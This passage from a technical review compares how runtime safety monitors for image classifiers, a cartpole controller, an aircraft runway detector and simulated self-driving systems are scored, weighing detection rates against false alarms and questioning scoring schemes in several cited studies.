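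The OOD scores were not a reliable way to pick the best monitor. Guérin and colleagues statistically compared every pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, once using OOD scores and once using scores based on actual errors, and the results differed. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest detection rate when scored on errors, but the OOD scores did not show this. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see in the error-based scores.

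These comparisons make most of the monitors look better than they would in operation. For every monitor except Outside-the-Box, which needs no threshold, the researchers used the threshold that best balanced detection rate and precision. Finding that threshold requires the correct answers, which an operator would not have.

Scoring monitors on actual errors also suggests a better way to build them. The ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, and engineers usually include such pictures when they teach a monitor what normal inputs look like. Guérin and colleagues left them out when building a simple version of Outside-the-Box. Its average detection rate over the 54 scenarios rose from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The gain is small but statistically significant, and the change adds no overhead during operation.

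An earlier paper, *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning* (Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues, 2021), tested three monitors on 79 datasets and found them no more accurate than a random monitor.

### Two monitors on CIFAR-10

A monitor can catch many faults simply by rejecting a lot of pictures, so it is useful to compare it with random rejection. Guerin and colleagues, who also wrote about evaluation, published an experiment that lets readers make this comparison.

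They trained a small network that reached 79% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test pictures, then changed the brightness of those pictures to create unfamiliar ones. Both of their monitors learn what normal features look like for each class and reject outliers. One takes its features from the classifier, and the other from an auto-encoder, a separate network that learns to compress and rebuild pictures. The researchers set both monitors cautiously, so that each would reject 30% of the training pictures.

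The first three rows below are their results when they scored the monitors on the classifier's errors. The other rows follow from those three.

| Measure | Auto-encoder monitor | Classifier-feature monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gain (faults caught) | 0.184 | 0.074 |
| Residual Hazard (faults missed) | 0.140 | 0.251 |
| Availability Cost (false alarms) | 0.304 | 0.154 |
| Share of pictures rejected | 49% | 23% |
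| Detection rate | 57% | 23% |
| False-alarm rate | 45% | 23% |
| Alarm precision | 38% | 32% |

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the classifier's error rate, about 32%. Alarm precision is 38% (0.184/0.488) for the auto-encoder monitor and 32% (0.074/0.228) for the classifier-feature monitor.

A monitor that rejected pictures at random would also have a precision of 32%, because 32% of all answers are wrong. The classifier-feature monitor therefore does no better than chance, rejecting 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the correct ones. The auto-encoder monitor does slightly better. It catches 1,840 faults in every 10,000 pictures, compared with about 1,580 if it rejected the same share at random, but it also rejects 3,040 correct answers.

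Guerin and colleagues then scored the same decisions by whether the monitor had rejected the pictures with altered brightness. This reverses the score for two kinds of rejection. If the classifier correctly labels a brightened ship and the monitor rejects the picture, the rejection now counts as a success, although it was a false alarm in the first scheme. Rejecting a picture of an unaltered cat that the classifier mistakes for a dog now counts as a false alarm instead of a caught fault.

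Under the brightness scheme, the auto-encoder monitor had a much higher Safety Gain than the classifier-feature monitor, because its features reveal altered brightness better. Its error scores make it a doubtful choice, however, since it discards nearly half of all correct answers and barely beats chance. The classifier gets 21% of unaltered pictures wrong, and even a monitor with a perfect brightness score would accept all of those errors.

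Guerin and colleagues say the choice of scheme should match the purpose of the whole system, without saying which scheme is better. In their later paper on the 27 datasets, they take the firmer position that monitors should always be scored on errors.

### Larger networks

CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and the networks in these experiments are old, so we can infer little about a modern system from the exact rates. But larger networks have not removed the difficulty. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that monitors built from a classifier's features or label scores cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. A classifier learns only what it needs to separate its own classes. They trained one on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it told apart with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped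 with the cats', and the Mahalanobis monitor scored an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. The classifier has no label for dogs, so it misclassifies every dog, and each one the monitor accepts is a missed fault.

They also tested 14 larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, monitors based on the label scores still accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. This is partly because some familiar pictures are hard to label. A photograph that shows objects from two classes makes the network uncertain even though it isn't unfamiliar. Li and colleagues count an alarm on such a picture as a mistake, which is right if the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs. But if the network has also chosen the wrong label, the alarm catches a real fault, so their results do not show how well uncertainty detects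 errors.

One of their experiments shows that training a classifier to get a better OOD score can make the system worse. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to be uncertain about unrelated pictures. This improved OOD detection on most of the novelty tests, but it cut the classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on pictures with covariate shift. The classifier now fails more often in conditions it used to handle, but a tester who looks only at the OOD score will see an improvement.

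### A controller that copes with unfamiliar conditions

The same gap appears when the learned component controls a machine. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses cartpole, a standard simulated problem in which a controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole hinged on top. The controller is a simple neural network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons. A run is safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays within 2.4 units of its starting point.

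They measured safety by the smallest margin left at any step *t* of the run, known as the robustness value:

min over *t* of min(12 − |pole angle|, 2.4 − |cart position|).

A positive value means the run was safe. If the pole leans by at most 9 degrees and the cart moves by at most 1 unit, the margins are 3 and 1.4, so the value is 1.4.

The researchers then varied the gravity, the pole's length and its mass, and ran 100 simulations of each setting. They also calculated how likely each run's sequence of positions and angles would have been in the training environment. For many settings, this likelihood dropped sharply while the robustness value stayed high. The controller performed well on average when the pole's mass changed, but it did worse as gravity increased and over a certain range of pole lengths. A monitor that stopped every unfamiliar run would have prevented some failures under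 strong gravity but raised many false alarms when only the mass had changed.

The published results are averages for each setting, so they do not give a false-alarm rate. The runs are also short, so a pole that would have fallen at step 30 counts as safe.

Lin and colleagues conclude that a monitor should predict safety violations directly. Theirs predicts the machine's next few positions, calculates the robustness value and raises an alarm if that value is below an allowance for prediction error. The allowance grows when recent predictions have been too optimistic, which protects against unfamiliar conditions but also causes more false alarms. To limit these, the researchers retrain the predictor on the sequences it got most wrong.

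The allowance is set to cover the prediction error 90% of the time, but the guarantee applies to a long-run average. Over 200 steps, the longest run in one of the two driving tests, the guaranteed coverage with these settings is only about 80%. The method also assumes that the monitor has error-free data on the machine's position and every obstacle. An aircraft with GPS may come close to meeting this assumption, but a pedestrian detector's monitor usually can't, because finding the obstacles is the task the network might get wrong.

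### The case for rejecting unfamiliar inputs

There is still a good argument for rejecting unfamiliar inputs. One of the three monitors in Dario and colleagues' runway-detection experiment rejects images with extreme values of properties such as brightness. They argue briefly that a model with little or no training data for such images "could not be trusted".

Guérin and colleagues say that scoring monitors on errors is easy because testers have labelled data, but this is true only for conditions that somebody has photographed and labelled. If no test picture contains smoke, nobody knows how accurate the network is in smoke or whether an error monitor works there. The dogs that looked like cats show that a network and a monitor built from its features can fail together. When evidence is missing for both, rejecting the input is a reasonable default.

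The argument does not cover errors on familiar inputs, so Dario and colleagues combine several kinds of monitor and insist that testers score an OMS monitor on whether the model's predictions are correct. Guérin and colleagues want tests that score monitors on errors to include unfamiliar pictures.

The right default also depends on what happens when the monitor rejects an input. Li and colleagues point out that many users would rather have a model that handles noisy images, or images from a different hospital, than one that only flags them. Discarding one video frame may be harmless, but an unnecessary emergency stop can endanger people.

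The argument from missing evidence also no longer applies once someone collects the evidence. It was prudent to reject brightened pictures before anyone had tested the CIFAR-10 classifier on them. After the test, an engineer can weigh the 1,960 errors that would be prevented by rejecting all 10,000 pictures at the first brightness level against the 8,040 correct answers that would be lost.

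## Runway detection: three kinds of monitor on one landing system

The classifier experiments scored monitors on wrong labels for small photographs. A study by Dario and colleagues, presented in Lyon in August 2026, applied the same kind of scoring to images from aircraft landings. They fitted one runway detector with three monitors. One checks for conditions outside the operational design domain (ODD), one for images unlike the training data (OOD), and one for signs that the model itself has gone wrong (OMS). All three were tested on the same images and the same errors, so their figures are directly comparable.

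### The detector and the rule for a correct answer

The landing system is meant to work out the aircraft's position from a camera in its nose. Cappi, Cohen and colleagues divide this task into three stages in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024). A detector draws a rectangle around the runway, a second stage finds the runway's four corners inside that rectangle, and a conventional calculation turns the corners into a position. The monitoring study covers only the detector.

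That detector is YOLOv5-n, a reduced version of a popular network that finds objects in a single pass over the image. Its images come from a public collection that Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues (2023) describe in *LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection). Most are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio, which renders satellite imagery from any chosen position. Ducoffe and colleagues knew the coordinates of each runway's corners, so their software could label every image automatically by calculating where the corners appear.

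Dario and colleagues count a detection as correct if it overlaps the true rectangle by at least 0.7. The overlap of rectangles *A* and *B* is the area they share divided by the total area they cover:

IoU = area(*A* ∩ *B*) / area(*A* ∪ *B*).

Many applications accept 0.5, which allows a sideways shift of 33 pixels for a true rectangle of 100 by 100 pixels. The stricter rule allows 17. An image counts as a real fault if the detector misses the runway or draws any rectangle that matches no true rectangle.

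This rule is strict, but it differs from what the next stage needs. Cappi and colleagues ask for a rectangle that contains the whole runway with a margin on each side. A 120-pixel square centred on the 100-pixel runway box meets that requirement but counts as a fault because its overlap is only 0.69. A box of the right size shifted by 17 pixels passes, although it may cut off a corner of the runway.

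The detector was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images of 79 new runways. This does not quite match the study's report that the detector found 78.1% of runways, because with exactly one runway per image, it would be wrong on at least 21.9% of images. The difference is about 37 images, too few to affect the comparisons below.

### The landing cone

Cappi and colleagues base the ODD on a "generic landing approach cone", which limits six measurements of the aircraft's position and attitude.

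| Measurement | Permitted range |
|---|---|
| Distance to the aiming point on the runway | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles (about 150 m to 5.6 km) |
| Vertical angle of the approach path | −2.2° to −3.8° |
| Sideways angle from the centreline | −4° to 4° |
| Yaw (heading relative to the runway) | −10° to 10° |
| Pitch (nose up or down) | −8° to 0° |
| Roll (banking) | −10° to 10° |

The ODD adds four conditions. The runway must have the standard stripes at its start, it must be fully visible, the aircraft must be inside the cone of only one runway, and the weather must be clear daylight. Cappi and colleagues explain that they added the weather condition because their image generator could not simulate bad weather or realistic night scenes. They had no evidence that detectors fail in, for example, light rain. They later added Microsoft Flight Simulator as an image source and called the weather restriction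 obsolete.

Only 64% of the LARD training images were inside the cone. One likely reason is that Ducoffe and colleagues generated approaches by adding bell-curve noise to the middle of each range, which can push a measurement past any limit. If each of the six measurements were independently in range 93% of the time, all six would be in range for about 65% of images.

Dario and colleagues discarded the training images outside the cone. They trained the detector on 6,410 of the remaining images, from 22 runways, and kept 1,458 images of five other runways for validation. Splitting by runway matters because pictures of the same runway are so similar that a random split would validate the detector on images much like those it was trained on. They left the test set unfiltered, so it contains images from outside the cone.

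### How each monitor decides

The ODD monitor compares the six measurements with the table. In service, the measurements would come from satellite and inertial sensors, but in the experiment they came from the records stored with each synthetic image, so sensor errors did not affect the results. LARD does not record weather, so the monitor cannot check the clear-daylight condition and would accept an image taken in thick fog.

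The OOD monitor, whose method comes from a drone project, reduces each image to four numbers: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. The researchers fitted a statistical distribution to each number over the training images. The monitor rejects an image as unfamiliar if any of its four numbers falls at the extremes of its distribution, for example in the outermost 1%.

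The OMS monitor is a version of Outside-the-Box, a monitor for classifiers. In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) take a layer's neuron values for correctly classified training inputs and group similar ones into clusters for each class. For each cluster, they store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form a box with one dimension per neuron. During operation, the monitor accepts an answer only if the new values fall inside one of the boxes for the predicted class.

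In a small example from Henzinger and colleagues, inputs correctly assigned to one class produced values from 0 to 0.04 at one neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 at another. The monitor would accept (0.03, 0.30) and reject (0.10, 0.30). It is fast because it needs only a few comparisons per neuron.

The monitor raises a false alarm when a correct answer lands just outside a box because the training data were too narrow. It can also accept a wrong answer that lands in an empty corner of a box, where no training example fell. Clustering shrinks the empty corners, but tighter boxes reject more correct answers.

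Dario and colleagues applied the boxes to the last layer before the detector's output, using one set of values for each rectangle the detector draws. They ran the monitors in series. The ODD and OOD monitors come before the detector because they do not need its output, and the network can skip any image they reject. The OMS monitor comes last. The system keeps an image only if all three monitors accept it, so their order affects the computing time and which monitor is recorded as rejecting an image, but not which images the system rejects.

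### Results on ordinary images

The first three columns of figures are the published results. The other three follow from them and from the 20.2% error rate.

| Monitors | Safety Gain | Residual Hazard | Availability Cost | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
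| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% | 21% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% | 27% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% | 26% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 24% |

Together the monitors caught about 215 of the 447 errors and rejected about 688 of the 1,765 correct detections. If detections were rejected at random, 20% of those rejected would be errors. The ODD monitor caught about 102 errors and the OOD monitor about 91, while rejecting the same number of images at random would catch 92 and 85 on average. Chance alone would typically shift such counts by seven or eight, so on ordinary images neither monitor was clearly better than rejecting one image in five at random.

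The OMS monitor did much better. It caught about 88 errors, where random rejection would have caught 47, and raised fewer than half as many false alarms as either of the other two monitors.

Much of the halving in Residual Hazard comes from rejecting 41% of all images. In the images that all three monitors accept, 17.7% of the rectangles are still wrong, compared with 20.2% without the monitors. A landing system that relied on each accepted rectangle would therefore be only slightly safer per rectangle.

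Combining the monitors gives a gain of 0.097, which Dario and colleagues describe as nearly the sum of the separate gains (0.127) and take as evidence that the three types complement each other. The result shows that the monitors do not duplicate each other, but the same would be true of three monitors whose decisions on wrong images were unrelated. With the same detection rates, three such monitors would together catch 51% of errors, and the real ones caught 48%.

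A better test is what each monitor adds to the other two. Adding the OMS monitor to the ODD and OOD monitors catches errors on a further 2.3% of images and wrongly rejects a further 3.6%, so 39% of the extra alarms are real. Adding the OOD monitor to the ODD and OMS monitors also catches errors on a further 2.3% of images, but wrongly rejects a further 10.8%. About 18% of those extra alarms are real, the same as the share of errors among the images the other two accepted.

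The OOD monitor rejected a surprisingly high 19% of ordinary test images. If its limits were set at the outermost 1% of each of four properties, it should reject only a few per cent of images that resemble the training set. The training images show only 22 runways, so many of the 79 new runways in the test images may have had unusual colours or surroundings. A more varied training set might remove many of these false alarms without a change to the method.

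If a better detector were wrong on 2% of images and the monitors' detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about one in 40 alarms from the full set of monitors would be real, compared with about one in 22 from the OMS monitor alone.

### Results on corrupted images

For the second test, Dario and colleagues altered the images with five corruptions from a standard set, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) designed for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* to imitate problems that occur in ordinary camera use. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a picture taken in low light, defocus blur an unfocused lens, and frosted blur the view through frosted glass. The other two are fog and changes in brightness. The researchers applied each corruption at three levels of severity, which produced 15 versions of the 2,212 images. The corruptions did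 not change the aircraft's recorded position, so the ODD monitor could not detect them and the researchers left it out.

Hendrycks and Dietterich recommend testing at several levels because the same corruption can be harmless or destructive depending on its strength. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (Levy Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) added ten levels of synthetic fog to videos of drones. The drone detector's score fell by 96% from clear air to the thickest fog, and most of the fall came in light to moderate fog. The runway detector was affected far less, with errors rising from 20% of images to 24%, 26% and 29% at its three levels. Knowing that an image contains fog is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular detector will fail.

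The table gives three of the 15 conditions and the average of all 15.

| Condition | Detector wrong | Errors the OOD monitor caught | Correct detections it rejected | Errors the OMS monitor caught | Correct detections it rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild Gaussian noise | 32% | 100% | 99.7% | 12% | 17% |
| Severe fog | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
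| All 15 conditions | 41% | 82% | 71% | 19% | 17% |

Under mild Gaussian noise, the OOD monitor's Residual Hazard is zero because it rejects 99.8% of all images, even though the detector was right on 68% of them. In severe fog, the detector was right on 70.7% of images, and the monitor rejects most of these, amounting to 66.6% of all images. Dario and colleagues describe the monitor as highly effective at rejecting corrupted images. It is, but in these conditions it also rejects so many correct detections that the detector is of little use.

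Under medium frosted blur, the monitor does not even work as an off switch. Wrong detections made up 0.386 of the total, and the monitor missed most of them (0.327 of the total). It was also more likely to reject a correct detection than a wrong one. A monitor that measures a few chosen properties protects only against changes that affect those properties. Frosted glass smears small details but leaves the overall brightness and colour of a picture mostly unchanged, which may be why the four properties stayed within their limits.

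The OOD monitor's alarm precision did not exceed the detector's error rate by more than about 1.5 percentage points in any of the 15 conditions. The monitor can distinguish noisy images from clean ones, but not predict which of several equally noisy images the detector will get wrong. It still has some value across conditions because it rejects nearly all images in the severe noise and severe brightness conditions, where the detector is worst.

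The OMS monitor lost most of its advantage. Under severe Gaussian noise, where the detector failed on 82% of images, the monitor caught only 6% of the errors and rejected 46% of the correct detections. Dario and colleagues explain that the monitor depends on the network's internal values, so anything that disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor. The design suggests a more specific cause, which is that the boxes check one set of values for each rectangle the detector draws, so there may be nothing to check when it draws none. Levy Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari found that their detector failed in fog mainly by missing drones and losing confidence. If the runway detector fails in the same way, the OMS monitor is weakest against the most common error in bad conditions.

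### Rare conditions and everyday false alarms

Dario and colleagues defend the OOD monitor's rejection of corrupted images on the ground that such corruptions are "relatively rare in practice". If 1% of images in service were corrupted, with the same mix of corruptions as in the test, they would add only about 0.004 to the monitor's Availability Cost. But the uncorrupted images would add 0.149. About 97% of the false alarms would therefore come from uncorrupted images, which this defence does not cover.

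Nobody has measured the 1%. Hendrycks and Dietterich define a classifier's robustness as its average accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs in the real world. Calculating a monitor's overall negative effect requires the same weights. The runway study reports each condition separately, so an operator with weather records could calculate this effect for a particular airport.

Rare conditions also persist across consecutive frames. Fog can affect almost every frame of an approach, so the OOD monitor would reject nearly all of them and the system would be unavailable for the whole landing. The same number of rejections scattered over many flights would do less harm, because the system could often wait for the next frame. Dario and colleagues score every image independently, so their 41% rejection rate does not show how many landings the aircraft would have to complete without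 the system.

Training the detector on the difficult conditions may have fewer drawbacks than rejecting them. Levy Birkental and Mohammadi Ziabari trained a second drone detector on clear and foggy images together. It did better than the first at every level of fog but lost 9.1% of its accuracy in clear air. Its performance still collapsed in the thickest fog, so a monitor would still be useful there.

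Dario and colleagues conclude that the current monitors leave availability too low for safety-critical systems, and they call this loss of availability a major open problem for all three types. Their figures support this, since even the OMS monitor, the best of the three on ordinary images, discards one correct detection in twelve while catching one error in five.

### Checks on the runway's corners

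Other researchers have built monitors for the stage that finds the runway corners, where small errors matter more. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) adapts an integrity check from satellite navigation, which rejects position fixes when the measurements behind them are inconsistent. Four corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns, so the test can use the two extra measurements to detect a misplaced corner without needing a list of familiar images.

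*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* checks instead whether the network has found runway features such as edges and threshold markings. Its monitor uses 34 of 512 internal features and reaches an AUROC of 0.96, but on a much easier test than the one where the box monitor had 38% precision. The monitor had to accept images that all showed the runway and reject crops that no network could have solved, because all four corners were out of the frame.

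The network probably made serious errors on many of the images the monitor was supposed to accept. According to the paper, an error above two pixels can put the estimated position wrong by hundreds of metres, and the network's median error on test images was 1.9 pixels. Nearly half the images therefore had errors close to or above that limit, yet the test counts accepting them as correct. The result shows that the monitor can detect whether a runway is present. Showing whether it can also detect a badly placed corner would require a test scored on position errors.

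### Correct detections outside the design domain

About 352 of the false alarms in the first test were correct detections made from outside the landing cone. The detector was wrong on 22% of images outside the cone and 20% of those inside, so being outside the cone barely affected its accuracy. Whether these rejections should count as false alarms is debatable.

The argument against counting these images is that the ODD monitor did what its specification requires. Cappi and colleagues note that the designers of an automated driving system must ensure that it operates only within its ODD and is switched off elsewhere. On this view, a correct detection from outside the ODD was luck, and the system was never guaranteed to make one. Dario and colleagues partly agree. They place the set of inputs the model can handle entirely inside the ODD, because the model should never receive any others. Their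 Availability Cost nevertheless includes the 352 images.

Removing the images outside the cone leaves about 1,758, and the detector is wrong on 345 of them. The OOD and OMS monitors catch 113 of those errors and reject 336 correct detections. The false-alarm rate of the whole system falls from 39% to 24%, but alarm precision rises only from 24% to 25%.

The argument for counting rejections outside the ODD is that designers choose its boundary and can change it. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) changed the cone for *LARD 2.0*, a larger collection that covers airports with several runways. They narrowed the sideways angle from 4° to 3°, widened the permitted yaw from 10° to as much as 24°, and allowed up to 30° of roll far from the runway. An aircraft 5 kilometres out with a yaw of 15° is outside the old cone and can be inside the new one. If rejections outside the ODD aren't counted,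 a designer can improve a monitor's score by shrinking the ODD, even though the operator loses the same landings as before.

Bougacha and colleagues had the same problem when scoring detectors. They defined an "Extended ODD" for runways seen from just outside the cone, where at least one measurement exceeds its normal limit but stays within twice that limit. A detector trained only on runways inside the ODD still found 4,632 of the 8,178 runways in this band. A second detector, trained on runways from both the ODD and the band, found 7,808. On a standard detection score from 0 to 1, the same output from the second detector scored 0.627 when its detections in the band counted as mistakes and 0.694 when those runways counted as valid targets.

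The proposed score picks, after the fact, whichever set of runways in the band gives the detector the best result. The detector is therefore not penalised for missing a runway there or for finding one. This makes comparisons between detectors more stable, but because the score always resolves doubtful cases in the detector's favour, it would hide the downside of a monitor that rejects everything near the boundary.

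Counting images outside the ODD separately is more informative for evaluating monitors. Testers can report the share of these images and the detector's error rate on them, then score the monitors only on the images inside. In this study, 20.5% of the images were outside the ODD, the detector was wrong on 22% of those, and the false-alarm rate inside was 24%. An operator can then see that the cone excludes a fifth of the test images, although detection errors are hardly more likely outside it than inside. There may be other reasons to keep the cone, since an aircraft far outside it may be in no position to land even if the detector finds the runway.

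## Simulated driving: warnings before a failure and alarms on safe runs

The runway study scored every image separately, but a car can steer slightly wrong for several frames and recover, or leave the road through many small errors. Testers of driving systems therefore score alarms over time. An alarm usually counts as correct if it comes within a set period before a crash or lane departure, and as false if no failure follows. A monitor's scores can change a great deal depending on the length of that period and whether testers count frames, windows or whole runs.

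### SelfOracle and the window before a failure

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) describes SelfOracle, a monitor that several later studies use for comparison. SelfOracle monitors networks that learned to keep a car in its lane by imitating a human driver. It is an auto-encoder trained on images from normal, sunny driving, so it reconstructs such images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Its score is the reconstruction error, the average squared difference between the pixels of the original and reconstructed images.

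The researchers assumed that nobody can collect examples of every failure in advance, so they set the alarm threshold from normal driving alone. They fitted a gamma distribution, a curve with a long right-hand tail, to the reconstruction errors. The designer chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, and the threshold is the value that errors exceed with that probability under the fitted distribution. In their example, the distribution has shape 15 and rate 392, so the average error is 15/392, or about 0.038. The threshold is about 0.056 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.065 for a 1% rate. SelfOracle averages the errors of several consecutive frames so that one odd frame does not trigger an alarm.

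The study tested three driving networks on three tracks in Udacity's simulator. It added rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle, some in combination, and varied their intensity over 60 seconds, so the car passed gradually from conditions it could handle to conditions it could not. It ran 72 two-lap simulations, nine of them in the original weather. After each crash or departure from the road, the simulator put the car back on the track.

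To score the alarms, the researchers divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. They reserved the 50 frames before each failure, over four seconds, for a fallback to act, so an alarm that began there was too late to count. An alarm in the 30 frames before those 50 counted as a caught fault. They ignored the 60 frames after each failure, while the car recovered. They treated the remaining windows as normal and counted an alarm in any of them as false.

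The table gives the results for the variational auto-encoder, one of the two best versions.

| Measure | Threshold set for 5% | Threshold set for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Faults caught | 405 of 526 | 294 of 526 |
| Detection rate | 77% | 56% |
| False alarms in changed weather or light | 1,027 of 8,649 windows (11.9%) | 619 of 11,827 windows (5.2%) |
| Alarm precision in changed weather or light | 28% | 32% |
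| False-alarm rate in normal conditions | 4.6% | 0.2% |

The paper's introduction reports a 77% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate in normal conditions, but no version achieved both at the same threshold. At the threshold that caught 77% of faults, the false-alarm rate was 4.6% per three-second window, or roughly one false alarm a minute on a sunny track. The stricter threshold would raise a false alarm about every 25 minutes, but it missed 44% of the faults.

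Unlike many campaigns, this one counted false alarms in unfamiliar conditions that the car handled safely. The 11.9% rate covers only the start of each alarm, because the researchers assume that a fallback takes over at once and drop the windows that follow if the alarm continues. They scored 16,242 normal windows for a version that never raised an alarm, but only 8,649 for the version in the table. If the missing 7,593 windows were all continuations of false alarms, as the rule implies, the monitor was in alarm for about 53% of the safe driving in changed conditions. An operator whose cars have to wait until the rain stops would care more about that figure than about the 11.9%.

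The monitor also predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as it did shortly before they happened. The researchers warn that the tracks may partly explain this, because they had so much bad weather that an alarm was likely well before any failure. Some of the early alarms may therefore have been responses to rain rather than predictions of a crash.

### Later monitors and different windows

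SelfOracle raises a false alarm when the driving network handles a scene unlike those its auto-encoder was trained on. *Confidence-driven Weighted Retraining for Predicting Safety-Critical Failures in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Tonella, 2021) reduces these alarms by retraining the monitor during use. When the monitor raises an alarm but a separate measure, such as the car's distance from the centre of the lane, indicates good driving, the system adds the images to the monitor's training data without manual labelling. The method cut false alarms by a large margin without reducing the share of failures predicted. It depends on the separate measure, so a scene that the car got through by luck could also enter the training data.

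An image monitor can miss failures caused by a defective driving network, because a badly trained network can leave the road on a sunny track even when every image looks familiar. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) therefore examined which pixels most influenced the steering. In normal driving these pixels cluster around the edges of the lane, and before a failure they may spread into the background. ThirdEye predicted up to 98% of more than 350 failures, up to three seconds ahead. Its advantage over SelfOracle was largest for networks that the researchers had deliberately made faulty.

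Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared both monitors with ensembles. An ensemble is several copies of the driving network, each trained from a different random starting point, and it raises an alarm when the copies disagree about the steering angle. The comparison used 265 failures, some from bad weather and some from faulty networks.

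| Monitor | Detection rate, 1 second before failure | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | Average alarm precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |

The older monitors' scores differ from their original scores partly because the windows changed. Earlier tests used a fixed window of 15 frames, but the recordings came from computers running at different frame rates. Fifteen frames last 1.5 seconds at ten frames a second and half a second at thirty. Grewal and colleagues used each recording's frame rate to make every window cover the same amount of driving time.

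According to the paper's abstract, the ensembles detected most failures "without any false alarms", but the paper is inconsistent about where it counted false alarms. The method section describes counting them in simulations with normal weather, while the results section describes precision as measured in anomalous conditions. If the method section is right, the precision figures leave out alarms in rain or fog that the car handled well.

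### A low rate per frame and a high rate per run

*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) lets us compare the two ways of counting on the same data. The paper presents a monitor that reads the messages passing between the parts of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. It tests the monitor in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The highway test had 75 runs, averaging about 22 seconds, or 434 frames, and 25 of them ended in a collision.

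They chose thresholds on separate data to give false alarms on 5% or 1% of safe frames. They then scored whole runs in two ways, counting an alarm either if any one frame exceeded the threshold or only if three frames in a row did. The table shows results for the monitor before the extra rounds of training the paper proposes. The last column is calculated from the published precision and detection rates.

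| Target rate per frame | Frames needed for an alarm | Collision runs with an alarm | Safe runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| 5% | 3 in a row | 25 of 25 | 39 of 50 |
| 1% | 1 | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 |
| 1% | 3 in a row | 16 of 25 | 19 of 50 |

A target false-alarm rate of 5% per frame led to an alarm on 84% of safe runs. Requiring three flagged frames in a row before an alarm removed only three of those 42 alarms, because most false alarms lasted longer than 0.15 seconds, the length of three frames at 20 frames a second.

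Scoring whole runs can also make a monitor look better than it is. An older rule-based monitor in the same test raised an alarm in three of the 25 collision runs, but never within three seconds of the collision. It therefore caught three faults by the run score and none by the frame score. The same uncertainty affects EvoEye's warnings. Its median warning came 4.2 seconds before the collision, so at least half of the collisions had a warning at a moment that the frame score counts as safe. Cheng and colleagues point out that an earlier warning is not always better, since a very early one may be unrelated to the collision.

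### FAME: turning a requirement into a monitor

Unlike the monitors above, which learn what normal or dangerous driving looks like, the FAME method in *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) starts from a written requirement. It is meant for silent failures, in which a network gives a confident wrong answer and no error message. Yang and Wang tested it in CARLA on YOLOv4, an object-detection network, used as a pedestrian detector.

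The requirement covers any object classified as a pedestrian within a 30-metre cone in front of the car. The detector's confidence in that object must be above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while the object remains in the cone. Engineers write such a rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measurements may change over time. For example, the formula

G((distance < 30 and pedestrian) → F[0, 0.1](confidence > 0.8))

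means that whenever a pedestrian is closer than 30 metres, the confidence must exceed 0.8 at some point within the next 0.1 seconds. G stands for "always" and F for "at some point in this interval".

Software then converts the formula into a small program. If the rule requires a certain share of frames to pass, the program stores the most recent results and counts the passes. For example, if 90% of the last 40 frames had to pass, the program would raise an alarm at the fifth failure in that window. The pedestrian monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the detector.

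Before the final test, engineers try to make the rule fail by introducing sensor faults, bad weather and hidden objects. If the rule raises an alarm when there is no real hazard, they adjust its thresholds or windows. This should reduce false alarms, but engineers need separate scenarios to estimate fairly how many remain. Yang and Wang do not state whether they kept the tuning and test scenarios separate.

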